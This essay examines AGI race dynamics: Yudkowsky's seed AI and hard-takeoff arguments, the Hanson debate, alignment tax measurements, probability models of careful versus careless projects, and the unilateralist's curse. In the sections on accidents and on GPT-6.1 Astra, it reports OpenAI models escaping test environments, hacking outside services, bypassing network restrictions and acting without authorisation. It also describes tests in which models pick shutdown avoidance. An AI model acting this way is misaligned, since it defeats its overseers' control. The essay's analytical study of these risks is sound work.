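# Who is likely to build the first AGI: careful and careless projects in the race

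## What is a seed AI project, and why would it matter who finishes first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build one, and some take more precautions than others. A precaution is any work or waiting that should lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as testing, security against theft, holding back a finished system, or alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Projects range from careless ones, which accept little or no delay for the sake of precautions, to careful ones, which accept substantial delay.

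The worry that a careless project might build AGI first is older than any of these companies. It grew out of an argument that the statistician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than its makers could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature on alignment is about that condition.

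Good's machine starts out above the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) begins with a less capable system, the seed AI, which is built to improve its own design. Its makers need only bring it to the point where it can take over that work. Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that hoped to build the first safe AI itself, and he called the goal of alignment "Friendly AI". A seed AI starts a process called recursive self-improvement. People now use that term more broadly for AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better, whether the system rewrites itself or trains a successor. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.

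A seed AI project may reach its finish line before it builds AGI. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that a system without general intelligence could already begin improving itself without limit. On that assumption, the decisive moment is the handover, when the machine becomes the main researcher, and a project could reach it with a system that still fails at many things people do easily.

### Why the first project's care might settle the outcome

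Yudkowsky expected what he called a hard takeoff, with superintelligence arriving weeks or even hours after self-improvement began. He thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, and he also argued that a designer of Friendly AI should plan for the fastest one out of caution. He compared the designer to the engineer of a toll bridge, who should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, even though someone forecasting the bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic.

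The faster capability grows, the more a head start matters. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is some 8,000 times ahead, and reaching the same point three months later hardly helps the runner-up. (Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only illustrative.) Yudkowsky concluded that the first self-improving AI to pass human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", with no rival able to check it.

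Software companies normally release a product, find the faults and patch them, but the makers of a seed AI could not count on doing the same. Yudkowsky wrote that designers should drop the assumption that someone can always pull the plug on the first version. They should instead plan for a first version with no unrecoverable errors, because by the time anyone noticed a wrong goal, the system might be beyond correction. The goals the first project had instilled, on purpose or by accident, would then shape everything that followed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) compares the first self-improving AI to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but mattered because it was first.

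An aligned winner could also use the same enormous lead to protect people from whatever came next, as Yudkowsky hoped it would. Who finishes first matters because, on this view, one project's habits at one moment determine whether the world gets the best outcome or the worst.

The whole argument depends on the speed of takeoff, which nobody could measure in 2001 or 2010. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but that the easy ones come first and the rest get harder. They guessed that the first effect would be stronger, partly because they thought the missing ingredient was software. By the time someone wrote the right program, they thought, there might be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it.

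### One runaway project or many competitors?

The economist Robin Hanson thought the picture of a single runaway project was wrong. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" was their word for a very sudden takeoff). Yudkowsky called the issue local versus global takeoff, meaning whether one project pulls far ahead of the world or the world speeds up more or less together.

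Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and assembled a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

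Hanson doubted that a few more brilliant ideas would have saved the plan. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users rather than a single team. Information also leaks, so competitors copy whoever is ahead. Hanson noted that one early form of life seems to have wiped out all others, while the gains from farming and industry were spread far more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. If AI resembles industry, the leader will be only somewhat ahead, and its competitors will remain close enough to catch up.

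Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of the factors that let a winner dominate and added recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A better AI researcher can immediately be put to work on AI research, while a better computer mouse does little to make the next invention easier. He used recursivity, together with the way early wins make later wins easier, to explain why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's laboratory did not. He also expected less leakage than Hanson did, because competitors who think they are racing for the Holy Grail share less than scientists do. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

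If Yudkowsky was right, the care taken by the winner is nearly all that matters. On Hanson's view, no single project's habits decide much, and the average level of care across the field matters more. But Yudkowsky had already asked in 2001 whether, in a world with many AIs, serious harm would take a majority of them or only one. If one is enough, the least careful project could be dangerous even if it is far behind the leaders.

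### The candidates have changed

In 2001 Yudkowsky pictured the race to build AI as a contest of brilliance. He expected the intelligence needed to create AI to fall slowly as computers got faster, until the best existing project could meet the requirement. That project could be a small team with a clever design. Today's candidates are companies with huge data centres, and their AI already does part of the research.

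Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing figures on this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, carried by KSL. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. In June 2026, Anthropic had written in *When AI builds itself* that its models still fell short of a system that could design its own successor unaided.

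An outside estimate followed in November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. So the recursion Yudkowsky pointed to now exists, and it is considerably stronger than anything Engelbart's team achieved, though still far from producing a takeoff in weeks.

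The leaks Hanson counted on look less dependable than they did in 2008. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's training curves and remarked that labs rarely share even those. The hardware glut in the 2010 argument would also take a different form now. These companies spend heavily on computing power while they are still looking for the right software, so nobody has a stockpile of idle hardware. Yet a company that trained a seed AI in its data centre could run a great many copies of it there the next day.

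None of this settles which of the two men is right. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judges that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance, and that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### What "careful" can mean

Projects are hard to compare on carefulness because it has at least four dimensions, and a project can do well on one and badly on another.

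The most visible sign of a project's care is the share of its resources that goes to precautions. A Reuters story on KSL reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it classed work that equally served safety and capability as capability work. Yudkowsky expected even a project devoted to Friendly AI to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the system as on Friendliness. A small share could be enough if alignment turns out to require few resources, but even a large share can be useless if the company won't delay a release in response to its safety work.

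A project's safety delay is the extra time it needs because of its precautions. This delay is separate from how much the project spends on safety, and it has the most direct effect on who wins the race. A rich company can have almost no safety delay if it funds a large safety team that works in parallel with everyone else, while a poor one may have to stop building in order to test.

Projects can also differ in how much risk they will tolerate at launch. Two companies might run identical tests, get identical results and disagree about whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster is acceptable. Or they might agree on the acceptable risk but estimate the odds differently. A developer who sincerely sees no danger will launch early, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish this from recklessness.

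Willingness to stop is a separate matter, since a project can be careful in its daily work and still have no point at which it would halt. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which labs would adopt common limits on capability and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Such a promise doesn't require a lab to hold back until it reaches a limit. Until then, outsiders can count the lab's safety staff and computing power, but they can only guess whether it would keep its word.

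### Two ways a race can go wrong

People who say that racing makes AGI dangerous may be making either of two claims. The first, the selection effect, is that careless projects are more likely to finish first. The second, race pressure, is that competition makes every project, including the eventual winner, take fewer precautions.

Suppose a careful project needs 24 months to build an AGI and another six for precautions, while a careless rival needs 27 months and takes no precautions. The rival finishes first, at month 27, even though it builds more slowly. Yudkowsky and colleagues had this selection effect in mind when they warned of an arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win.

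If the careful project learns about its rival and cuts the six months of precautions to two, it finishes at month 26 and wins. But its AGI has only a third of the precautions its makers thought it needed. This effect, called race pressure, can do damage even when no careless project wins.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that if computing power ever became so plentiful that brute-force methods could produce an AI, a project that "cheated" on Friendliness would succeed ahead of the others. In the same text, he recommended a "controlled ascent", a deliberate slowing of self-improvement so that alignment could catch up, but he added that the ascent should still be fast, and faster the shorter the project's lead. Although he believed that the first version had to be free of unrecoverable errors, he was already giving up some caution to keep the lead.

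The two claims need different evidence. A record of who won past races helps test the selection effect. Testing for race pressure requires knowing how the same project would have behaved without rivals, which is harder to find out. Race pressure can also remove the selection effect, because if competition pushes every project down to the same low level of care, there are no careful projects left to lose. Helping a careful project win addresses only the selection effect, and it does little good if the project must drop its precautions to win.

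Both assume that precautions slow a project down. If they added no time in the example, instead of six months, the careful project would win at month 24 with all its precautions in place.

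## Does skipping precautions make a project faster?

The argument that skipping precautions makes a project faster has three premises. The first is that precautions take time, money and people. The second is that a careless project can use any design that works, while a careful one has to pass over designs it can't make safe. The third is that the two projects are otherwise equal, with the same ideas, staff and computers. If all three hold, the careless project should usually finish first, because it has less work to do and more designs to choose from.

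A careful project is restricted to safe designs, so its fastest option can't be faster than the fastest design overall, which a careless project is free to use. But if the fastest design happens to be safe, the restriction doesn't slow the careful project. Most of the early dispute was about how likely that is.

### A proof of safety against anything that works

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) that development without a friendliness requirement would probably beat a provably friendly design. They were assessing the Singularity Institute's own plan, which, as they understood it, was to work out a complete theory of Friendly AI and then build an AGI from it before anyone else built one. They expected the institute's rivals to use "heuristic" designs, collections of techniques that work in practice although nobody can prove much about them.

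They also doubted that the careful project's proof, after years of work, would fully cover the machine it built. AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent, had so far led only to toy programs, and any real machine based on the institute's theory would need shortcuts too. Fox and Sotala therefore wanted some effort to go into imperfect safety measures for imperfect designs. They said they would rather have a 40% chance of carrying out a plan that was 40% safe than a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. That works out to a 16% chance of a good outcome instead of 10%.

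Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the essay that the institute did not want perfection for its own sake. He argued that a self-improving AI might modify itself a billion times, and that if each modification carries a small, independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, failure becomes almost certain. (At one chance in a hundred million per modification, the goals would survive all billion about once in 22,000 tries.) He thought a designer content with a 40% chance would never examine the problem closely enough to discover that the real chance was about zero, which would make the 16% in the comparison illusory.

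His reply did not dispute that the careless route is faster. Another commenter, evidently on the institute's staff, wrote that its design probably would not have a lead over others. Fox and Sotala had already granted that the pure-theory approach might be the only hope if an intelligence explosion immediately followed the first AGI. So the two sides largely agreed about which route was faster, but disagreed about takeoff and about whether low-effort precautions would work.

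### How long is the delay?

In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Yudkowsky compared a project that cuts every possible corner with a responsible one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. Both have the same ideas and similar computing power. He proposed that the responsible project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, it would take at least three years if the other project took two, and at least eight if the other took six.

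He attributes most of the extra time to ordinary engineering. The careful project lets the AI improve only small parts of itself, so its programmers do by hand what a careless rival leaves to its AI. They also build separate systems to monitor the AI, and they don't run it on rented cloud computers because they don't trust the cloud company with the code. People must approve the major steps, and when something surprising happens, the team stops to find out why instead of trying patches until the system runs again.

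A large safety team working alongside everyone else could not take on much of this. Yudkowsky discussed the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) with its critics in 2013. In that discussion, which Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he guessed that specifying the right goals would be 10% of the work. The other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that those goals kept working as it improved itself. He also thought that another safe design, an AI that had no goals of its own and only answered questions, might take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI.

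Yudkowsky supports the 50% figure only with analogies. NASA wrote nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These comparisons make some delay very plausible, but they don't show how long it would be, and he had no measurement from an AI project. They also come from fields where the customer wants safety because the product fails without it, whereas an AGI could be finished without being aligned.

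### What a year's delay does to the odds

In a simple model, a careful and a careless project would finish at the same time on average, except that safety precautions delay the careful one by *d* years. Their finishing times are independent and normally distributed (following a bell curve), each with a standard deviation of σ years. The gap between them has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the careless project wins with probability Φ(*d* / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

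| Safety delay | Careless project wins, if σ is two years | Careless project wins, if σ is half a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 54% | 64% |
| One year | 64% | 92% |
| Two years | 76% | 99.8% |

A one-year delay for precautions reduces the careful project's chances much more when both projects run on a predictable schedule. With a standard deviation of two years, luck often outweighs the delay, and the careful project still wins about 36% of the time. With a standard deviation of half a year, it wins only 8%.

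Treating the two projects' finishing times as independent overstates the careful project's chance of winning. Much of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is about how hard the problem is, and both projects face the same problem. If it turns out to be hard, both will be late. The careful project can therefore overcome the careless project's advantage only through luck that the two don't share. Suppose the finishing times have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a standard deviation of two years. A one-year advantage then gives the careless project an 87% chance of winning, compared with 64% if the times were independent.

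A one-year head start gives the careful project even odds again, whatever the standard deviation. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, a later version of the argument, calls for a highly safety-conscious group with more than a year of lead and enough secrecy to keep it. A careful project with several careless rivals would need a longer lead, since any one of them might get lucky.

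Everything here depends on *d* being positive and on the projects being equal in other respects. People have attacked both assumptions.

### Could safety research produce the better design?

Fox and Sotala reported that some people at the Singularity Institute thought the institute's approach would be faster. This group believed that nobody could add safety to a finished AI, so research on Friendliness had to settle basic questions about how an AI should work, and the answers would help anyone trying to build one. They also believed that other teams were following misguided principles and would succeed only when hardware became powerful enough for crude methods.

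Luke Muehlhauser, who worked with Yudkowsky at the institute, expected the opposite. In the MIRI conversation he said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", with an architecture very unlike one designed for safety from the beginning. His prediction has been more accurate so far. The leading systems are huge neural networks, and nobody can prove much about their goals. Companies improve them by trial and measurement, and the theory of Friendliness has not produced a competing system.

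Even if safety research had uncovered a better architecture, the institute might not have gained a lead, because a careless project could have copied the architecture and left out the safety measures. The institute's staff worried about this, and the commenter who conceded that they probably had no lead also described an upcoming meeting about whether to publish one of their results.

### Alignment that pays for itself

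A better objection begins with what customers want. Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the institute's critics in the 2013 conversation. He suggested that an AI's safety might be correlated with whether it worked, so that many dangerous designs would fail before they could threaten anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but saw no reason why a working AI has to be safe.

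Researchers now use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written at OpenAI around the end of 2022, Jan Leike divided it into lost performance, development expense, and the time needed to make a newly trained model fit for release.

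Leike's main example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. People compared the model's answers, and further training made it more likely to give the kind they preferred. Leike guessed that this had cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The first version took about nine months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could reuse its code and data to get a fairly good model in three months.

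This alignment work gave OpenAI a better product for most uses. Most customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, and in one comparison people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to an unaligned GPT-3 with 175 billion. A company that skipped the work would have had a worse model to sell and less money to build the next one.

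Other precautions put customers off. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses, and competitors with fewer restrictions became more widely used. Leike noted that the products differed in other ways too, but he still thought that losing even 10% of a product's performance to precautions might be too much in a competitive market.

Recent measurements of how much general ability a model loses through safety training vary with the method. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this loss as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the loss inevitable and cites an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more general ability as it became safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey,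 finds that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) got a large improvement in alignment from a small change to the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them with added synthetic documents in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. The models then faced scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions they weren't written to cover. Average performance on seven standard tests fell by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth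 of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. However, these were small models choosing between two written options, which is very different from an agent with real opportunities to misbehave.

The tax doesn't obviously grow with model size either. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) covers 26 models and finds that safety training made many of them refuse more questions on sensitive cultural subjects, without making the answers they did give less accurate. Among the 17 safety-trained models whose size was public, size did not predict the tax, and how the developers had trained them mattered more.

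All these studies measure performance, but a race depends on time, and a method that doesn't reduce performance at all can still arrive a year too late. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* separates the two. It judges that teaching advanced AIs human values would give very competitive performance at a fairly competitive cost, but would probably take longer to get working than other approaches.

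### Accidents and staff

A careless project might also lose time to its own accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

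A second escape followed on September 20. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that an agent working on a search task got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company again paused its most advanced training. It abandoned the run in question and planned to start a new one with more alignment work.

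Carelessness can delay a project, and good monitoring can limit the damage. But the pause after the July escape lasted two weeks and affected only part of OpenAI's training, though the largest runs had to wait longer. To cancel out a one-year advantage, accidents would have to delay the careless project by a year on average, which would require something like a 50% chance of a two-year shutdown. Part of the delay was also OpenAI's choice, and a more careless company could have patched the hole and kept training.

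A government might take that decision away from the company. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in September 2026 AI executives were about to meet President Trump and faced new pressure to answer for misuse of their models. But if one company's accident leads to restrictions on all of them, the careful companies slow down too. Only a penalty aimed at the offender would change who finishes first. Other industries offer more evidence on how often the offender alone is penalized. The accident that matters most, losing control of a finished AGI, would come too late to affect who wins.

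The careful project may have better people. Muehlhauser said in the MIRI conversation that technical safety research attracted very able researchers more easily than work on strategy did, and many engineers would presumably rather not work somewhere reckless. But if precautions add 50% to the work, those people would have to work 50% faster to keep up. One participant in the 2013 discussion also pointed out that there were very able people elsewhere and a rival with moderate funding could quickly outgrow the institute.

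### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, rejected the institute's idea of what a careful project is. Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and had been the institute's director of research. Its supporters had been telling him that building an AGI without a proof of friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He could find no clear written argument for this, so he reconstructed one:

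1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with no respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A hard takeoff would probably end badly unless it began with a provably friendly design.

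Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible and doubted the rest. Human values had changed throughout history, and they struck him as robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof would rest on current physics, which might change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any system intelligent enough to matter, running on a realistic amount of computing power, would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. This was an example of the trade-off that Fox and Sotala described three years later. If he was right, a project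 that insists on a proof of safety would be delayed indefinitely.

He proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and studying how they behaved. People would develop a theory from the results, then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or first build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Under this plan, much of the work that makes AI safe also makes it capable, and a project that refuses to build anything learns little about safety or capability.

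Alignment research has mostly proceeded as Goertzel recommended, by building systems and experimenting on them. Tice and colleagues had to train and test models to discover the effect of their added documents. Goertzel's objection is strong against a project that waits for a perfect theory before it builds anything. But his own plan also includes a point at which people may decide to pause, when the systems are strong enough for the decision to matter. He accepted that others might use early systems to build a superhuman AI hastily and said that people must guard against this, but he gave no method for doing so.

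### Precautions that consist of waiting

Developers profit mainly from alignment work that fixes faults users can notice. An assistant that ignores instructions loses customers, so its developer has a reason to fix it. The original worry was about faults that appear only when a system becomes more powerful. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy 10,000 times in a row because that is its only way of making them smile. Its tests are accurate and its customers are satisfied, but once it can produce smiles directly, it no longer needs to make people happy.

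Leike saw a similar problem in his own figures. The drop from nine months to three came from reusing a method that he expected to fail on more capable models, whose work people would struggle to judge. He wrote that if alignment fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very hard to coordinate.

Money can shorten such a wait. AI systems can do some of the alignment research, and Leike calculated that if this work would normally take 1% of a new model's development cost, even a 1,000% tax on it would raise its share to only 11% of that cost. After the July escape, OpenAI put more computing power into understanding how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. But a company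 can't test a finished model until the model exists, and if the tests reveal a fault, it has to delay the release or accept the risk.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers presumably want, but according to Beaumont, OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. At a briefing on OpenAI's new safety measures a month earlier, its chief scientist, Pachocki, had spoken of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", Axios reported. A rival that doesn't wait gains the time a careful company spends waiting. If a company holds back development for three months at each of four model generations, its safety delay is one year.

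## Do many competitors favour the careless?

A careful project with one careless rival can still win if safety work delays it only briefly or it gets lucky. With many rivals, its chance shrinks, even if carelessness saves little time, because any of them might finish first. Projects also misjudge danger, so if each launches when it believes launching is safe, the one that most underestimates the danger launches first.

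### The odds in a crowded field

Suppose one careful project faces *n* careless ones, all equally capable. Before any safety delay, each project's time to AGI is exponentially distributed with rate *r* per year, so the average time is 1/*r* years and an unfinished project always has the same chance of finishing in the next month. The careful project then needs another *d* years for its precautions.

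A careless rival is still unfinished after *t* years with probability exp(−*rt*), so all *n* rivals are still unfinished with probability exp(−*nrt*). If the careful project builds its AGI in *t* years, it finishes at *t* + *d*, and it wins only if no rival has finished by then. Averaging over every possible *t* gives its chance of winning:

∫ *r* exp(−*rt*) × exp(−*nr*(*t* + *d*)) dt = exp(−*nrd*) / (*n* + 1), with *t* running from zero to infinity.

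Without a delay, the careful project would have the same chance as everyone else, 1/(*n* + 1). The delay multiplies this by exp(−*nrd*), the chance that *n* unfinished rivals all stay unfinished for another *d* years. If the average time is five years, the results are:

| Careless rivals | Careful project wins, no delay | Careful project wins, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 22% |
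| 5 | 17% | 6% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |

The number of rivals accounts for more of the careful project's losses than the delay from its precautions. Against five rivals, the careful project loses 94% of the time, but it would lose 83% of the time even if its precautions took no time.

The table probably exaggerates the effect of the delay, because adding rivals also shortens the race. Six independent projects that average five years each would produce the first AGI after ten months on average, so a one-year delay is longer than the typical race. If the first AGI took five years on average regardless of the number of projects, a one-year delay would lower the careful project's chance against five rivals only from 17% to 14%.

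The more common kind of project has the advantage of numbers. With *m* careful projects instead of one, the chance that one of them wins is exp(−*nrd*) × *m*/(*m* + *n*). If five careful projects faced one careless project, a careful one would win 68% of the time despite a one-year delay, again assuming an average time of five years each.

In the formula, a rival with a tenth of the careful project's rate counts as a tenth of a rival. Fifty hobbyists, each with a hundredth of the careful project's rate, together count as half a rival.

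An exponential finishing time suits a race that depends on a lucky insight, because past work doesn't bring a project closer to finishing. It fits less well if AGI comes from years of steady scaling, where a project two years behind would rarely win and a delay would reduce a project's chance of winning by more. The rivals' finishing times are also correlated, so ten rivals give the careless side fewer than ten independent chances.

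More competitors may also mean more danger, whoever wins. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled a race in which a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all the labs have at stake. Total risk rose with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated.

### The most optimistic project goes first

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin brought wild rabbits to Australia, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate what happens when any member of a group can act without the others' consent. Even if all the members want what is best for everyone, the group acts too often, because whoever is most optimistic about the action decides whether it happens.

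In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* agents estimates it with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*.

Suppose that launching an AGI has a true value of −1 and that each project's estimate has a standard error of 1. A lone project launches wrongly if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five projects, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one launches wrongly 58% of the time. With ten projects, this rises to 82%.

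No project in this example is reckless or has biased estimates. Among five such projects, the most optimistic still overestimates the value of launching by 1.16 standard errors on average. The same effect, known as the winner's curse, occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

The curse is strongest when the danger is hard to see. If the true value is −2, a lone project launches wrongly about 2% of the time, and at least one of five does so 11% of the time. At −3, the chance that at least one of five launches is below 1%. When the available evidence clearly points to disaster, a project would launch only if it made a very large error or didn't care about the danger.

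Having many independent decision-makers helps when the action is a good one. If the true value is +1, a lone project wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but all five do so only about once in 10,000 tries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought it closer to the right level. The historical record is a weak guide to AGI, because people had a second chance after most past mistakes.

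### Shared information and shared mistakes

Projects that pool what they know can nearly remove the curse. If all five average their independent estimates and act on the result, they launch wrongly about 1% of the time instead of 58%. If they take a majority vote, they launch wrongly 3% of the time. Projects that can't communicate can still demand a wider margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad initiatives are equally common, four agents do best by acting only when their estimates are above 1 instead of above zero. In the example, this reduces the chance that at least one of four projects launches wrongly from 50% to 9%.

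Correlated errors weaken the curse too. AI companies read the same research, hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two projects' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five projects launches wrongly is 41%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 26%. If all five make exactly the same error, it is 16%, the same as for a lone project.

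But correlation also makes pooling less useful. At a correlation of 0.5, five projects that average their estimates still launch wrongly 10% of the time, and if their errors are identical, averaging does nothing. A shared bias is worse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that widespread optimism could lead even a single agent to act wrongly.

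A race makes these remedies harder to use. Bostrom and colleagues advise an agent about to act alone to ask why nobody else has acted, since the others may have seen a problem. In a race to AGI, the others may not have finished yet. The agents in the model care only about the common good, whereas companies also want to win. Pooling information can also mean giving secrets to a competitor.

The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who acts, but an AI company may think its own AGI would be safer than a rival's. The worse the catastrophe such a company fears, the more reason it has to hurry, and the less it demands before launching first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the name "unilateralist's curse" to this result.

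The 58% figure applies only if five projects are all able to launch. A project with a year's lead decides alone for that year, so the chance of a wrong launch that year is 16%. Like the numbers formula, the curse depends on how many projects are close to the front.

### Seventy-two projects

The first attempt to list every AGI project was Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. It found 45 projects in 30 countries, and most of the projects were not active on safety. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, used better search methods and found 72 projects in 37 countries. It also found that at least 70 projects had existed in 2017, so the first survey had missed more than a third.

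The 2020 survey sorted projects by what they had published about AGI safety:

| Engagement with safety | Projects |
|---|---|
| Active: dedicated work on it | 18 |
| Moderate: acknowledged the issue, no dedicated work | 12 |
| Dismissive: called the concerns wrong or misguided | 4 |
| Unknown: too little information to judge | 38 |

If all 72 projects had been equally likely to finish first, and only the 18 active ones were careful, a careful project would have won only a quarter of the time, even without delay. But some of the 38 unknowns may have worked on safety privately, and the 72 were far from equal. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 had between five and 15. Only four had about 50 or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, and two brain research projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. OpenAI and DeepMind were collaborating on safety research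 at the time.

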